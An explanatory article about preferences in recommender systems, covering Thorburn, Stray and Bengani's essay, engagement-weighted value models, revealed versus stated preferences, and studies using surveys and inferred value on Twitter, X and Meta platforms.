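# What It Means to Give Users What They Want: Thorburn, Stray and Bengani on Preferences in Recommender Systems

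## The essay, its authors and how recommender systems rank items

*What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* is an essay by Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani about the preferences of people who use recommender systems. It appeared on Medium, a blogging site, on 11 March 2022. A recommender system is an algorithm that chooses which items from a large set to show a user. The Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News all depend on one. Such systems learn mostly from what people click, watch and share. Stray works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's announcement, also titled *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), summarizes the essay's thesis that watching what people choose cannot show what they want or what is best for them.

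People's choices need not show what they want, since they sometimes choose from habit or take the least bad option. What they do want may not be good for them. Even a platform that knew exactly what its users wanted would not know whether giving it to them improved their lives. This account of the essay is based on published summaries and its authors' other writing.

Thorburn, Stray and Bengani also suggest remedies. The blogger afairless, in *Preferences in Recommender Systems*, quotes the sentence that introduces two of them, which are to ask people what they want instead of only watching what they do, and to use models that separate motives, behaviours and outcomes. Asking can be as simple as a survey whose answers feed into the ranking. The proposal about models is more abstract. For example, someone might open a video out of boredom (a motive), watch it to the end (a behaviour) and go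 to bed late and annoyed (an outcome). A log of watch time records only the behaviour.

### The authors and their series

Thorburn is a computer scientist and, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's profile *Luke Thorburn*, a final-year doctoral student at King's College London who studies how recommender systems affect society, above all the risk that they escalate conflicts. Thorburn has also consulted for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and advised Meta. Bengani works in computational journalism as a fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The Tow Center's *Pri Bengani* lists investigations of mysterious networks of local news outlets, WhatsApp groups during an Indian election, and Facebook's inconsistent labeling of posts.

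Stray is a senior scientist at CHAI who specialises in the design of recommender systems. He and the researcher Renée DiResta recently developed one called MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and adjust. DiResta and Kramer (2026) introduced it in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, and Stray (2026) invites other developers to copy the design in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*.

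The essay is part of Understanding Recommenders, a series by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani. Thorburn told STAI CDT (2023), a doctoral training centre for safe and trusted AI, that they wanted to explain the social effects of recommenders to people in policy and civil society who may not have a technical background, without oversimplifying the technical detail. Each article covers one theme, such as preferences, engagement, amplification, transparency or influence, and they hoped the articles would remain useful references for some years. Thorburn said that regulators and platform employees had written back approvingly.

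KGI reports that the series has also been cited in three US Supreme Court cases, involving Google and NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that works on civil liberties online, cited it in two friend-of-the-court briefs, which outsiders file to inform the judges. It filed one in *Gonzalez v. Google* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2023) and the other eleven months later, in a pair of cases about Florida and Texas laws on content moderation (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2023). Both briefs refer to the articles on how recommenders work and on engagement, but neither refers to the essay on preferences. Stray was also one of six technologists who joined the *Gonzalez* brief. The citations are good evidence that lawyers found the series a useful technical reference, but they don't show that anyone at the Court considered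 the essay's thesis.

The *Gonzalez* plaintiffs wanted to hold Google liable for recommending Islamic State material on YouTube, not merely for displaying it. Stray and the other signatories replied that engineers cannot separate the two, because any service with more items than it can show must select some and put them in an order. In its *Brief of Center for Democracy and Technology and 6 Technologies* (2023), CHAI explains that it cares about the case because it worries about what recommenders do to people and societies, but it holds that liability should depend on whether the platform contributed to harm, whatever type of algorithm it uses.

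### From a large pool to one screen

Platforms have so much material that they have to rank it somehow. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in its *Gonzalez* brief that a typical Facebook user might have more than a thousand new posts from friends waiting at each login. Showing the newest posts first is also a ranking, and it gives the most exposure to whoever posts most often. Facebook tried a purely chronological feed in 2018. According to a press report that the brief cites, users marked more posts as irrelevant, and the company's measures of spam, misinformation, harassment and hate speech rose sharply.

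An earlier article in the series, *How Platform Recommenders Work* (January 2022), describes how the large platforms rank items instead. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray pieced the process together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They concede that each kind of source has its limits, but they repeatedly found the same design, a four-stage pipeline that cuts an enormous pool of items down to the handful on a user's screen.

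The pipeline begins with moderation, which here means only automated filters, though the word usually also covers writing policies, human review and appeals. Each filter screens for one category of unwanted material, such as nudity, copyright violations or false information about public health. It may remove an item or flag it so that a later stage can rank it lower. Platforms typically moderate items once for all users, whereas the remaining stages depend on the user and the context.

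Candidate generation comes next. The pool may still contain millions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens an app, so a quick method reduces it to 500 or so that might plausibly interest the user. On a service built around following people, the candidates are mostly what those people have posted since the user's last visit, plus some highly ranked posts the user has not yet seen. Services where users don't follow anyone, such as Netflix, commonly use a small, less accurate version of the final ranking model that needs less computation. Engineers may train the small model to imitate the large one. The YouTube homepage and Instagram's Explore view work roughly this way. If the small model wrongly excludes an item, the large model never evaluates it.

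At the ranking stage, the system scores each candidate item and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest. The score should reflect how valuable it would be to show that item to that user at that moment. Thorburn and colleagues say that every recommender serves several parties, so the score combines value to the user, the item's maker, the platform and society.

The system scores each item separately, which can produce a dull or lopsided list. If one political story has made people furious, ten posts about it may all score well. Re-ranking corrects for this by considering the whole list. Instagram's Explore view penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting the number of closely similar videos in a given stretch of the list. Sometimes people do need a run of similar items, such as during a breaking news event or when a listener has asked for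 one genre of music. The top items on the adjusted list form what engineers call the slate. The user sees these items, often interspersed with advertisements chosen by a separate recommender.

### Engagement and the value model

Most disagreement about recommenders concerns the number that the ranking stage produces. That number is based mainly on engagement, meaning user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time, which a platform records in normal use and treats as a sign of value. Some of this behaviour is explicit, such as pressing a button to approve of a post, but much of it is implicit, such as dwell time, the number of seconds a person spends looking at an item. Platforms have a practical reason to rely on implicit behaviour. As the signatories of the *Gonzalez* brief observed, rating things takes users time and brings them no immediate benefit, while implicit data accumulate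 without effort. The boundary between explicit and implicit is blurry, since someone who likes a post may be steering the algorithm or just encouraging a friend.

A platform cannot know in advance whether a given user will like a given post, so it predicts. Machine learning models, trained on records of past engagement, estimate the probability that this user will like the post, the probability of a comment, the probability of a share and so on. The value model is the formula that turns these estimates into a single score. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

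score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

Here Pr(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and w₁ is the weight the platform gives to likes. If each weight represents the value of an action, the score is the expected value of showing the post. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged.

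An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose two posts compete for the top place on a platform that counts only likes and comments.

| | Pr(like) | Pr(comment) | Score if a comment weighs 5 and a like 1 | Score if both weigh 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

With weights of 1 and 5, post B wins by 0.29 to 0.15. With equal weights, post A wins by 0.11 to 0.09. The posts tie when a comment counts for one and a half likes. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases. Better data could make the predictions more accurate, but data about what people will do cannot settle how much a comment is worth, so whoever sets the weights makes a judgement about value. The Center for Democracy & Technology based a constitutional argument on a similar observation in the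 NetChoice cases, telling the Court that a platform's algorithm embodies editorial judgements about what its users should see.

Platforms make these judgements in several ways. Some favour one kind of engagement, as YouTube does with watch time. Some assign negative weights to signs of displeasure, such as a click on Instagram's option to see fewer posts of a certain kind. Facebook varies the weights from user to user. Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to find the weights that best serve one overriding measure, such as retention (whether users keep coming back over weeks or months). In that case, people choose the measure rather than the weights. Weights also become outdated. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of designers making a like button bigger. More people then press it, so each press is weaker evidence of how much someone valued the post.

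Outsiders could only guess at the actual figures until 31 March 2023, when Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The formula was the weighted sum described above. Twitter kept the weights apart from the rest of the code because its engineers changed them often. They had already revised them once by the time Narayanan wrote. He approved of the heavy weight on negative feedback and the apparent absence of dwell time, a signal that tends to reward trashy posts that people cannot help staring at.

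The company, now called X, went further in August 2026. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool...*, reported that it was opening up more of its ranking algorithm. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reported that the release of 13 August included the weights in actual use. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an English guide to the same code, gives the same ratio, puts a reply at ten times a like, and counts some sixty predicted actions. It also cautions against taking the headline ratio literally, because the weights multiply predicted probabilities and a rare action has a low probability. Suppose a user has a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a 0.001 chance of copying its link (invented figures again). On a scale where a like weighs 1, the like adds 0.10 to the score and the copied link adds only 0.04. Documentation of X's 2026 code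 on the site Mintlify now lists dwell time among the predictions that make up the score.

Thorburn and colleagues state explicitly that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. Value models usually contain further terms, which they call integrity signals, such as the estimated probability that an item is low-quality news or comes from a site that exists only to carry advertisements. Suppose a filter gives post B a 0.20 probability of being such material, and the platform gives that probability a weight of −1. B's score falls from 0.29 to 0.09, and A replaces it at the top with 0.15. According to Mintlify's *Scoring and ranking*, X makes two more adjustments after the weighted sum. It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and changes the scores of posts from outside the user's own network.

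## Revealed and stated preferences

A platform that ranks by engagement assumes that clicks, likes and replies show what its users want. Economists call this idea revealed preference. It goes back to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, without making claims about what goes on in their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a person reveals that X is at least as good as Y if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. If they also never choose Y from a set containing X, they strictly prefer X.

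The definition only works if people choose consistently. Economists usually require that someone who picks X when Y is available never picks Y and rejects X when both are available again. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1993 that sensible people break this rule. The encyclopedia gives the example of a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Another person stays at a friend's house for tea, but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. In both cases the other options change what the choice means, even though the person feels the same about apples or tea, and an observer who sees only the choice will misread it.

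Sen's criticism also concerns what "preference" refers to. In older theories, people have preferences first and then choose. In Samuelson's approach, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, choice comes first and a preference is only a formal representation of it. By this definition, people always choose what they prefer, but it doesn't follow that getting it is good for them. If a preference is instead a state of mind, satisfying it is more plausibly good for the person, but people may fail to choose what they prefer.

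A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. One can treat the answer as another piece of behaviour, or as a report from someone with special access to their own mind. A platform that surveys its users because it distrusts their clicks must be treating their answers as reports.

### The argument for engagement

The case for ranking by engagement needs three premises:

1. People choose what they prefer.
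2. A platform can read those preferences from their choices.
3. Satisfying those preferences is good for them.

If all three are true, a platform does people good by showing them whatever they are most likely to engage with. The argument has some force, because people usually know their own tastes better than a company does, and a company needs a strong reason to override their choices for their own good. But *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways in which choices mislead. A person may be addicted, uninformed or coerced, may have lowered their expectations, or may want something that isn't available. The paper also cites the essay by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani on how hard it is to determine what anyone prefers. The problems it lists affect different premises.

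Addiction and weak self-control undermine the claim that people choose what they prefer. Stray and colleagues cite research in which people used social media less after abstaining for a while, or after the researchers let them limit their future screen time. Someone who sets a limit on Monday and scrolls past it on Tuesday has made two conflicting choices, and the theory of revealed preference gives no reason to favour Tuesday's. Personalised ranking may not be the cause of the addiction, since earlier research found broadcast television addictive in the same sense.

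It is hard to infer people's preferences from their choices when they lack information. Someone who clicks on a headline about a cure for back pain wants the cure, not the advertisement it leads to. People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences, but the platform records only the click. Coercion can cause a similar error. An employee might "like" all her manager's posts because the manager checks. She prefers doing this to risking her job, but the platform treats her likes as a sign that she wants more of the manager's posts.

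A platform also cannot learn what people think of options it never offers them. If candidate generation drops a post, the user cannot click on it, even if they would have liked it best. Behavior also depends on context. Stray and colleagues point out that the time people spend on an item can vary significantly with whether it was the first they clicked in a list. If older users read more slowly, a platform that treats reading time as a measure of satisfaction will also overestimate their satisfaction.

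Lowered expectations raise a different problem. A user who has only ever seen abusive comment threads may stop hoping for civil ones and settle for the least abusive. The platform correctly infers that the user prefers that thread to the others. But the preference has adapted to poor options, so satisfying it is weak evidence that the user's life is going well.

There are therefore two gaps, one between what people choose and what they prefer, and another between what they prefer and what is good for them. People can easily confuse the two when discussing social media. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* describes a man who acts on his immediate preference to keep scrolling. If scrolling isn't part of his idea of a good life, his choice conflicts with what he wants on reflection. If his preference comes from false beliefs or antisocial tendencies,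 satisfying it could harm him even if he stands by it.

Stray and colleagues give a clearer example of how preference and welfare can differ. In their hypothetical, a person asks to see dieting videos, but the platform can infer that they have an eating disorder, and research indicates that such videos are bad for people with eating disorders. The person's choices and stated preferences agree. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart the request, and leave the question open. More accurate data about what the person wants would not answer it.

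### A bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the gap between choice and preference mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume that the platform's only aim is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading them rather than from greed. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

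The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while system 2 is reflective and thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues take system 2's preferences to be what the user really wants. The user looks at posts or videos one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as system 2 is still interested.
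- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A visit has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user still cannot leave until an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W and brings nothing in return. Adding the phases gives

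expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this, so if the net utility of a visit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows some cases with v = 2 and W = 1, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
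| Holds system 2's interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderately moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Content that holds system 2's interest longer doubles both the length of visits and their value to the user. The platform could also double their length by raising moreishness, p, to five sixths, but then the user would gain nothing. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell these cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform varies only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. Beyond that level, the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

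Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that v = 2 + 0.8p and q stays at 0.8. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the user's utility rises from 5 to 6. After that it falls, but engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.90, when a visit lasts between 13 and 14 items and is worth nothing to the user. A platform might run a careful experiment, find that engagement and satisfaction rise together, and still go wrong by increasing p further.

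Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a more general result: if the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, then it is either more moreish or holds their interest longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen even to people with perfect self-control, for example when they watch a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything on it has roughly equal value.

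The model shows that engagement can mislead even a benevolent platform, but not how often it does. It assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them, which is doubtful for people who open an app for five minutes and stay for an hour. It also measures welfare by what system 2 wants, so it cannot represent the harm to a person with an eating disorder who sincerely wants dieting videos.

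### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's algorithm in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* to find out how far engagement and stated preferences diverge in practice. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them from view while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological set let the researchers separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

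Participants rated the tweets picked by the algorithm slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Its political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75). Across the whole timeline, the tweets it picked expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

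This is good evidence that revealed and stated preferences about political tweets differ. The evidence is weaker for tweets in general, because by users' own account the algorithm did no worse than a chronological feed, and perhaps a little better.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so they had rated. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. Giving people what they say they want may therefore reinforce what they already believe, which is the usual worry about echo chambers.

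Ranking by stated preferences may not have to increase people's exposure to their own political side. Half of the tweets came from an algorithm that selects for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the timeline had far less hostility and didn't show people more from their own side. They also cite an earlier study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly a deliberate preference rather than an impulse, in which case asking people to reflect will not remove it.

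In a later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 to compare their behaviour with their broader values. The accounts people followed tended to express the values they said they held, such as tradition or caring for others (average correlation 0.30). The posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against their values (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

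Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them poorly, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learns from these arguments and shows people more of them, though they recorded few replies and did not test this explanation causally. They also measured people's values rather than asking what they want to see, and someone who values kindness may still want to read about a war. Even so, the results suggest that some choices are much better evidence than others. Following an account and replying to a post both reveal preferences, but people usually think more before following.

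For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young American adults, who said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with low-quality posts. The researchers excluded four people who showed no such gap, so the study helps explain how people understand the gap but cannot show how common it is.

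### The case against asking

Stated preferences have problems of their own. Stray and colleagues warn that a survey's wording and context can change the answers significantly, and that people tend to give answers that others would approve of. Someone may say they want more foreign news because it sounds better than wanting celebrity gossip. Some psychologists cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think people construct their overall preferences when asked. Timing matters for a similar reason. The same person may say they want documentaries on Sunday morning and comedy after a long day at work, and it isn't obvious which answer a platform should use.

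People can also answer strategically once they know their answers affect the ranking. Stray and colleagues give the example of content creators, who have an incentive to say their work is relevant to as many users as possible. Users who want to bury a politician's posts could likewise claim to find them all worthless.

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, partly because, as Milli and colleagues note, people's answers may predict their behaviour poorly. Defenders of stated preferences can reply that predicting behaviour is not the goal. The empty bowl predicts whether the guest would eat more chips better than anything the guest said, but the host wants to know whether to refill it.

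I think that is too quick as a defence of surveys, though it does answer the objection.

A stated preference that predicts behaviour poorly may be a sincere wish that the person fails to act on, or something they said without meaning it. Actions that take effort or sacrifice can help show which. If people set limits on their own screen time, for example, that is some reason to believe them when they say they want to scroll less. The objection about context applies to both kinds of evidence, since an item's position on the screen affects clicks just as a question's wording affects answers. Most advocates of stated preferences want platforms to combine them with engagement data.

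Combining revealed and stated preferences still requires a view of what the data are evidence of. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that research on recommender systems mostly lacks one. Researchers commonly justify these systems as contributing to welfare because they estimate users' preferences and recommend good items accordingly. Khosrowi and Beck call this justification defective because the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They propose that researchers from several disciplines work out a better foundation.

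The charge applies well to the argument for engagement, which works only if "preference" means both something a platform can infer from clicks and something that is good for people to satisfy. Kleinberg and colleagues at least say which preferences they think count, and they show how clicks can fail to reveal them. But they too assume, rather than argue, that people are better off when their reflective preferences prevail.

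## Engagement as a proxy for what users value

A value model must assign a number to every item, but logs don't directly record a user's preferences or welfare. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that even a platform's own goal of keeping people entertained is too broad to determine which post a given user should see next. Engineers therefore optimise a proxy, a measurable substitute for what matters. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, treat the resulting errors as a case of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system act on the values of those it serves.

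Clickbait is one of the oldest examples. Early recommenders ranked items by predicted clicks, which rewarded striking headlines regardless of the content behind them. Engineers at Yahoo and Facebook added dwell time to the ranking because people who feel misled by a headline soon leave. But Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait and increase addiction, which is harder to measure. They present this as a possibility, not a finding. The potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows how it could happen, since content that is hard to stop consuming lengthens visits without making them better.

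YouTube made a similar change in 2012, when it began to maximise a mixture of clicks and watch time. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. We can't tell from the rise whether YouTube had served its users better or hooked them, because people come back in both cases.

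### Identify, operationalise, adjust

Stray and colleagues studied how large platforms tried to improve their recommenders and found that they usually took three steps. Designers first identify a problem and name it, for example "clickbait". They then operationalise the concept, which means finding a procedure that picks out instances of it. Usually people label some examples and a machine learning model learns to recognise the rest. Finally, the designers adjust the recommender so that users see less of it (or more, if the concept is desirable). They can add the concept to the model's training objective, prefer new features that reduce it in trials, or demote or remove individual items as the system serves them.

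This has worked for clickbait, which classifiers trained on human labels catch better than simple rules about dwell time do. But Stray and colleagues call the practice reactive, because companies address problems one at a time, often after they have spread. Each round of research, labelling and training takes months, if not years. Designers also have to notice a problem before they can fix it, so they tend to address first whatever troubles them and their friends, and their own moral views influence what counts as a problem. Some of the delay is unavoidable, since nobody can label clickbait before it exists, but it is harder to dismiss the objection that the choice of problems depends on what designers happen to notice.

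Thorburn, Stray and Bengani would rather involve users from the start. In one project they describe, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a volunteer food delivery service each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to match donations with recipients. The project's designers reported that the result was fairer. Another suggestion is to show people a summary of what they watched over the past month, give them time to reflect, and ask how happy they are with it. It is not clear that either method would work for billions of users.

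A proxy chosen to promote well-being can also disappoint. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and colleagues describe as an explicit proxy for well-being. When they wrote, nobody had published data on whether it worked. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook survey of 100,000 people from 2018, which found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Either the proxy was poor or its effect was too small to detect.

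### A Netflix engineer's objection

Vendrov and Nixon, who helped write the 2021 paper, had made a similar argument two years earlier in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. They complained that the most popular recommenders optimise whatever is easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied that it was unclear what "aligned" meant. People would certainly prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones, the engineer said, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. Without a way to measure alignment, the engineer could not tell whether anyone was making progress.

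Vendrov and Nixon held that the usual metrics correlate only weakly with what users care about. The objection to this claim is good, because nobody can establish a weak correlation without measuring both things. But beating random recommendations is a very low standard. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly above those of a chronological feed, and rated its political choices below the chronological feed's.

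A commenter in the same discussion asked what it would mean if Netflix followed its users' stated preferences and more of them cancelled. Netflix might have served them worse, or they might not have really wanted Netflix. The commenter added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions rather than viewing, so its interests match its users' as long as people pay for what they want. That argument is weaker for social media, where advertisers pay and companies profit from longer visits.

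### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

The first recommenders measured what users value by asking them. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the discussion network Usenet in the mid-1990s, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts. Platforms now survey a few users and predict how everyone else would answer.

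The platform first chooses a question. For Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, Meta asks "How well does this video match your interests?" and offers a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). It asks a random sample of users as they browse. Random sampling helps because a small fraction of users produces most of the clicks and comments, and a survey can also reach people who rarely click or comment.

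The platform combines each survey answer with what it knows about the user, the video and how the user behaved towards it, and trains a model to predict the answer from these data, much as other models predict likes. It can then run the model on users and videos the surveys didn't cover, and add the predicted answer to the value model as another term.

The two invented posts from the first section show how this can change a ranking. Post B scored 0.29 and post A scored 0.15 when a comment weighed five times as much as a like. Suppose a survey model gives A a 0.60 chance of a favourable answer and B a 0.30 chance. If the platform adds that prediction to the score with a weight of 0.5, A ranks first by 0.45 to 0.44. If the weight is 0.4, B still ranks first by 0.41 to 0.39. Someone has to choose this weight, as with the weights for likes and comments.

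Companies also choose the survey questions, so they can use a survey to justify a decision they have already made. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

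Five of the seven platforms that Cunningham and colleagues consulted already used such surveys. One said its predictions of users' answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual ones, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Even so, Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that its survey model increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. A weak prediction can still be useful if it adds information that clicks and watch time don't provide.

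### Value as a hidden variable

A platform can also try to infer what users value from their behaviour, without survey questions. Social scientists often measure things they cannot observe, such as political ideology, by inferring them from things they can. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, apply this method to Twitter's notifications. In their model, a notification either has value to the user (V = 1) or does not (V = 0). The platform cannot observe V, but clicks, replies and other behaviours are imperfect evidence of it. The platform would rank items by P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values an item given everything they did with it.

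The data alone cannot fix what V means, so the designers must choose one behaviour, called the anchor, and assume they know what it implies. Milli and colleagues chose the button labelled "See less often" and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. It follows that

P(button | click) = P(V = 0 | click) × P(button | V = 0 and click)

As an invented example, suppose users press the button on 1% of all the notifications they click, and on 4% of those they click but do not value. Then users do not value a quarter of the notifications they click, so P(V = 1 | click) is 0.75.

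The second percentage must be based only on clicked notifications, because people are more likely to press the button after clicking, probably because they have to see what a notification is about before they can reject it. Suppose that across all notifications without value, clicked or not, they press it only 2% of the time. Using this figure would give the incorrect estimate that half of the clicked notifications had no value. To avoid such errors, Milli and colleagues drew a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly depend on which others.

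They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users, assuming at the outset that half of all notifications had value. When they left out the arrows from clicking and opening to the button, a click lowered the probability of value to 0.32. When they included the arrows, a click raised it to 0.65. Watching a video raised it to 0.77, following a link to 0.84 and replying to 0.93.

The model also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. When someone opened the app from a notification on their phone's home screen and stayed for a long time, the probability of value was 0.91. When they clicked a notification in the app's notifications tab and stayed just as long, the probability was 0.64. The difference makes sense because the second user was already in the app and may have stayed for other reasons.

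The method replaces hand-picked weights with assumptions, some of them bold. Nobody can observe how often people press the button on notifications they don't value, so Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that none of the random notifications had value and that half of the algorithm's did. They call this step a rough heuristic, and warn that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, its notifications might get more clicks without being more valuable.

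The figure for replies is a reason to doubt the method, because Epstein and colleagues found that replies on X matched users' values poorly. The model can classify an angry user as satisfied if they reply and never press "See less often". Milli and colleagues checked that the model's results fitted their expectations, for example that a retweet was better evidence of value than a click, but they left comparing the results with survey answers for later. The Netflix engineer would get a number from this method and could at least see which assumptions produced it, but would not yet know whether it measured what users value.

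### Surveys and retention

Companies will be more willing to use such measures if the measures keep users coming back. Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 people from industry and academia for a day to establish what platforms knew about this, then looked for public evidence. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The normal feeds also used measures of quality, so the difference was not due to engagement alone.

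Engagement is an imperfect proxy even for retention. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking, including those that demoted clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted trashy videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. The usual pre-launch trial of one or two weeks would have misled both companies.

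There was less evidence on surveys. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

Researchers at Meta have since supplied some. In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The question appeared after videos chosen at random, including ones the user had skipped. The researchers asked other users whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time.

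Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model based on behaviour and background data was right 78% of the time. Adding users' answers to the question about returning raised accuracy to 83%, while answers to the other two questions made no significant difference. Among users with little recorded activity, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%.

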